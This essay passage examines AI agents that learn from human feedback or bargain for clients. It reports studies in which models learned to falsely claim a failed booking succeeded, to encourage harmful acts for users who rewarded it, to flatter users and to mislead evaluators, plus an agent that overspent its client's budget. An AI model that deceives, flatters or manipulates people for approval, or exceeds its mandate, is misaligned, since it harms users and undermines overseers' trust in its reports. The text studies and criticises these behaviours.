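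In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and the user could see only what the assistant wrote. Users gave poor ratings to an assistant that admitted the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly.

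In a further experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, and encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The model learned to use clues in the users' descriptions of themselves to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and continued to give the rest sensible advice, which is a best response to each type of user when approval is the payoff. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed hardly any change in the model, because the tests seldom resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

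Two obvious remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

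The users in these experiments were language models that the researchers had told to respond this way, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. However, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides direct evidence that training on approval can mislead people. This training made human evaluators worse at judging whether answers were correct, without making the model better at the task. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Training with a more accurate reward misled them far less.

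OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the model because users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks that several changes in the update combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

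More ratings of the same kind would not have reduced the flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer an AI that validates them unconditionally, even though this validation can worsen their perceptions and behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis that assumes unlimited data, and traces flattery to the preferences themselves, not to errors in learning them. Developers can make a model agree less by penalising agreement, but it is harder to keep the benefits of learning from feedback while doing so.

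An assistance game removes this incentive by rewarding the assistant for reaching the user's goal, whether or not the user is pleased. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for chat assistants, in which one language model plays a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another model, which is given the task, judges the result. For a programming assistant, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding a bug. The approach would still depend on a realistic simulated user. If the simulated user explains everything in the first message, as many now do, training will do little to teach the assistant to ask questions.

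## Whether an agent may profit from human mistakes

An agent with a good model of human error can protect people from their mistakes or profit from those mistakes. Safe exploitation methods, such as those for poker, limit how much an agent can lose when it tries to profit this way, but whether it should try depends on what the other person has agreed to and whom the agent works for.

A poker player who chooses to play against a program has agreed that each side may try to profit from the other's errors. That consent covers only the kind of opponent the player expects, so someone who joins a table of apparent amateurs has not agreed to play a program that remembers every hand.

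A person who asks an assistant for help expects it to catch their mistakes and has not entered a contest with it. An assistant that sells a forgetful user a subscription they already have is working against that user. An assistant may still use what it knows about a user's errors to help them, for example by sending a reminder when they are least likely to overlook it.

Bargaining with a stranger on a client's behalf is harder to judge. The stranger knows the other side wants a better price, but may not have agreed to anything more.

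### The argument for using a stranger's mistakes

Loyalty to a client is a reason for an agent to bargain hard within the rules, but it does not determine whether the rules should let the agent profit from a seller's mistake. An agent that lets a seller off a costly mistake gives away money its client could have kept. But every profession limits what its members may do for a client, and a lawyer who lies to get a better settlement cannot excuse the lie as loyalty.

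A second premise is that the stranger is free to do the same, but that freedom matters less if the stranger has a weak agent or none. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. In Anthropic's staff marketplace, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

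Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports the views of Michelle Vaccaro, who studied the 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Vaccaro believes strong models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

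The third premise, that ignoring mistakes leaves value unused, is wrong when the two sides are bargaining only over price, because every dollar the agent declines to take stays with the seller. Value is wasted when a mistake prevents a trade that would help both sides. Suppose a buyer would pay $50 extra for delivery this week, which would cost the seller $10, but the seller assumes the buyer is in no hurry. Correcting that mistake creates $40 for them to share.

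The client may also lose little if the agent shows restraint. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to look after everyone else's interests. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the more powerful Opus raised the score by six times as much. But these agents were trading free books with one another, so the result is weak evidence of what ruthlessness would earn from people who make expensive mistakes.

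### The argument against

People who bargain accept that they may bargain badly, but not that the other side may keep the benefit of a typing error or mislead them about what they are buying. The objection from consent is therefore stronger when a person is mistaken about what the deal is than when they are mistaken about how good a deal they could have got.

Scale makes small mistakes more serious. A salesperson who discovers a trick can use it on one customer at a time, while an agent can test thousands of phrasings and use the best one in every conversation. If a trick costs each customer $2, no customer has much reason to complain, but over a million sales it brings in $2 million.

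People who notice that an agent has profited from their mistake may retaliate or leave. Suppose a client expects ten more orders from a supplier and earns $100 on each. If the client's agent gains an extra $40 from the supplier's mistake, it puts $1,000 at risk, so exploiting the mistake loses money on average if it has more than a 4% chance of driving the supplier away.

This last objection rests on self-interest, so it does not apply when the other person never finds out. In Anthropic's marketplace, people with the weaker agent hardly noticed that they had done worse. Fear of retaliation therefore gives the least protection to the people who most need it, because they cannot tell that anything went wrong.

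### How well machines can steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to steer people's choices by controlling what they learned. Participants repeatedly chose one of two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was better overall.

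The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The steering program then trained against this model, as some of the poker programs trained against a model of one opponent. When it played 157 new people, they chose its target square 70% of the time. The program tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

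The participants were learning sensibly from misleading evidence, so better reasoning might not have helped them much. The program also had total control over what they saw, which a seller rarely has. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method for a better end, training a version that steered people towards a fair outcome in a social exchange game.

Two studies measured AI persuasion in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

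| What the AI did | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly about a British policy issue | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | Human persuaders: 7.3 |
| The same, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | Human persuaders: 0.4, possibly chance |
| Asked for a donation from a £1 bonus | 21.3p more on average | Professional canvassers: 6.6p more |
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 1 percentage point, possibly chance | One open conversation: 21 percentage points |

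The AI beat even elite debaters by 4.6 points. Most of its advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

People were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). An agent that made things up would therefore get little warning from people's reactions, and people would have little protection against its false claims.

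The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform, but 40% of users still never encountered it. Arguments for basic income were easier to slip in than arguments against, and the covert chatbot moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022. In the open conversations, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22.

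A negotiating agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the deal, because the other person has come to discuss it. The open conversations are therefore the closer comparison, although agreeing to a worse price costs a person money and changing an opinion about a policy doesn't. The donations involved real money, but at most £1 a person, and the effect on a new donation decision had disappeared about four and a half months later.

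### A price with a missing zero

Suppose a seller lists a $1,200 laptop for $120, and a client's agent that watches thousands of listings finds it first. The client may not be able to keep the laptop if the agent buys it, even though loyalty to the client seems to favour buying. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a party can cancel a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerns a basic assumption, makes the exchange materially worse for that party, and is not a risk that party had to bear. It must also be true that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A price that is wrong by a factor of ten usually gives the buyer reason to know of the mistake.

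Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, six buyers in Singapore ordered more than 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. The courts refused to enforce the contracts because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

The law is less clear about whose knowledge counts when a program does the buying. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed, mainly when writing the program, and found no knowledge of a mistake that would make the trades void. This test suits a program that follows fixed rules. But a language model can detect a pricing error during a purchase even if no programmer foresaw the sale, so a court would have to decide whether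 to treat that detection as the client's knowledge.

The agent should ask the seller whether the price is right. The client gives up little that the law would reliably have protected, and the seller never meant to sell at a tenth of the price.

A seller who asks $120 for a painting without realising it is valuable is in a different position, because $120 is the price the seller meant to ask. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that buyers should generally be free to keep quiet about information they worked to acquire, since otherwise few would make the effort. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that can value any painting in seconds at almost no cost, though someone paid to develop the agent.

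### A high first number

People's estimates tend to move towards the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a buyer would have valued a used bicycle at $300 but moves a quarter of the way towards the opening price that the seller's agent names. An opening price of $400 raises the buyer's estimate to $325, and one of $900 raises it to $450. The agent has created this error without saying anything false.

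Lawyers may bargain in this way. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. Under the official comments, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily do not count as material facts, and a lawyer generally has no duty to tell an opponent about relevant facts. Claiming to have another buyer at $800 when there is none is different, because it is a false statement of fact.

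The argument for hard bargaining is stronger here than with the missing zero, because the buyer knows that the seller wants a high price and can look up what similar bicycles cost. The argument weakens if the agent learns from past conversations how far each buyer drifts toward an opening price, and picks the one that will move that buyer most. The agent then fits its tactics to one person's weakness, as the program with the two squares did. Giving every buyer the same opening price would prevent this but lose some profit.

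Lawyers sometimes have to correct the other side's mistakes. In a 1986 opinion, the American Bar Association considered a lawyer who noticed that the other side had accidentally left an agreed term out of the final contract. It advised the lawyer to tell the other side's lawyer. Staying silent would have given the client a benefit the two sides had never agreed on.

### A confused elderly customer

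Suppose an elderly customer asks a phone company's chatbot how to reduce a bill, misunderstands the answer and agrees to a more expensive plan. The chatbot works for the company, but the customer thinks it is there to help. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer to pretend to be neutral, and require the lawyer to try to correct any misunderstanding about whose side the lawyer is on. The legal profession's rules don't bind a chatbot, but other laws apply.

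The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of exploitation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system exploits a vulnerability that is due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour, or that of someone in the same group.
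- The distortion causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm, but the harm must be significant. One overpriced phone plan may not qualify, although the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. The ban also does not cover a tired 40-year-old who makes the same mistake. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques could cover that case, but it also requires significant harm, and the preamble exempts common, legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising.

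Consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. If a trader could foresee that a practice would distort only the behaviour of a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test uses an average member of that group. The customer does not have to show significant harm.

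American law forbids practices that cause consumers substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and other benefits do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a trick that costs a million people $2 each could qualify. These laws mainly protect consumers from businesses, so they would do little for a private seller outwitted by a buyer's personal agent.

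The chatbot should explain the plan again, or pass the customer to a member of staff, before it completes the sale. It first has to detect the customer's confusion, which requires the same model of human error that it would need to profit from that confusion. A company therefore can't solve the problem by building an agent without such a model.

### What Anthropic has asked lawyers

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how its agents should negotiate for people. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable.

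One idea was to have the user sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and rules. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the company was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another.

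A signed mandate would clarify what the client wants, including whether the agent should correct a seller's mistakes. But the client cannot consent on the seller's behalf, and a mandate does not ensure that the agent follows it. Stanford HAI describes a buyer's agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone despite a $500 budget.

Anthropic's researchers have also suggested that AI agents may need certification modeled on the rules for human representatives, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. American stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Such rules would mainly protect clients, and would protect the other party only if the exam also covered how to treat them.

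### Agents that enforce a fair split

An agent that gives up exploitation does not have to let others exploit it. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken, which two players play over many rounds. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Counterpart gives way | Counterpart insists |
|---|---|---|
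| **Agent gives way** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Agent insists** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the counterpart always insists, the agent's best response is to give way and earn 0.25. A counterpart who knows this will keep insisting and earn 1 every round. An accurate opponent model doesn't help the agent, because the counterpart exploits the agent's readiness to best-respond.

If the two take turns insisting, each averages 0.625. This is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains, where a gain is the payoff above the 0.25 that a player could guarantee alone. If the agent keeps to the turns whatever happens, a counterpart who always insists gets 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the others. That averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 from taking turns. To make exploitation unprofitable in this way, the agent accepts an average of only 0.125 while the counterpart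 keeps insisting, half of what it would get by giving in.

In some games, a player can gain by breaking the agreement, so the agent has to threaten punishment. The threat works if the punishment lasts for enough rounds, K, that

K × fair payoff ≥ K × guaranteed payoff + gain from cheating + a small margin.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each prisoner serves two years if both lie, and a prisoner who confesses alone serves one year less. If the other prisoner then confesses in the next round, the cheater serves seven years instead of two. One round of punishment therefore adds five years, more than the one year that cheating saved, so K = 1 is enough. A short punishment is usually better with people, because they sometimes cheat by mistake and the punishment hurts both sides.

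DiGiovanni and Tewari propose LAFF, an algorithm with several strategies, each suited to a different kind of counterpart. It starts with the strategy that would earn the most if its assumption about the counterpart were right, and moves to the next if the results fall short. When LAFF finds evidence that the counterpart is exploiting it, it switches to enforcing the fair split. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that a counterpart who tries to exploit LAFF loses out by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

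LAFF can itself play unfairly. With one of its strategies, called Bully, it demands more than an equal share from counterparts who adapt to it, as many people would. A designer could remove Bully, but LAFF would then earn less from people who give way easily, and the designer would have to check how much of the proof still holds.

Other algorithms aim for a fair outcome without a Bully strategy. Michael Littman and Peter Stone published one in 2005 that punishes any departure from an efficient agreement, but an agent committed to it cannot learn to do better against someone with fixed habits. Another, UCRG, learns the payoffs as it plays and comes close to the egalitarian solution when paired with a copy of itself. It has not been proven to cooperate with anyone else, a weakness that self-trained agents also showed in Hanabi.

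LAFF also requires both players to know all the payoffs and to meet many times. Buyers and sellers usually hide their limits, and a single sale leaves no later round in which to punish anyone. An agent can still protect its client by checking the other side's claims and refusing any deal worse than a fixed limit. It can do both and still tell the other side about a mistake such as a missing zero.
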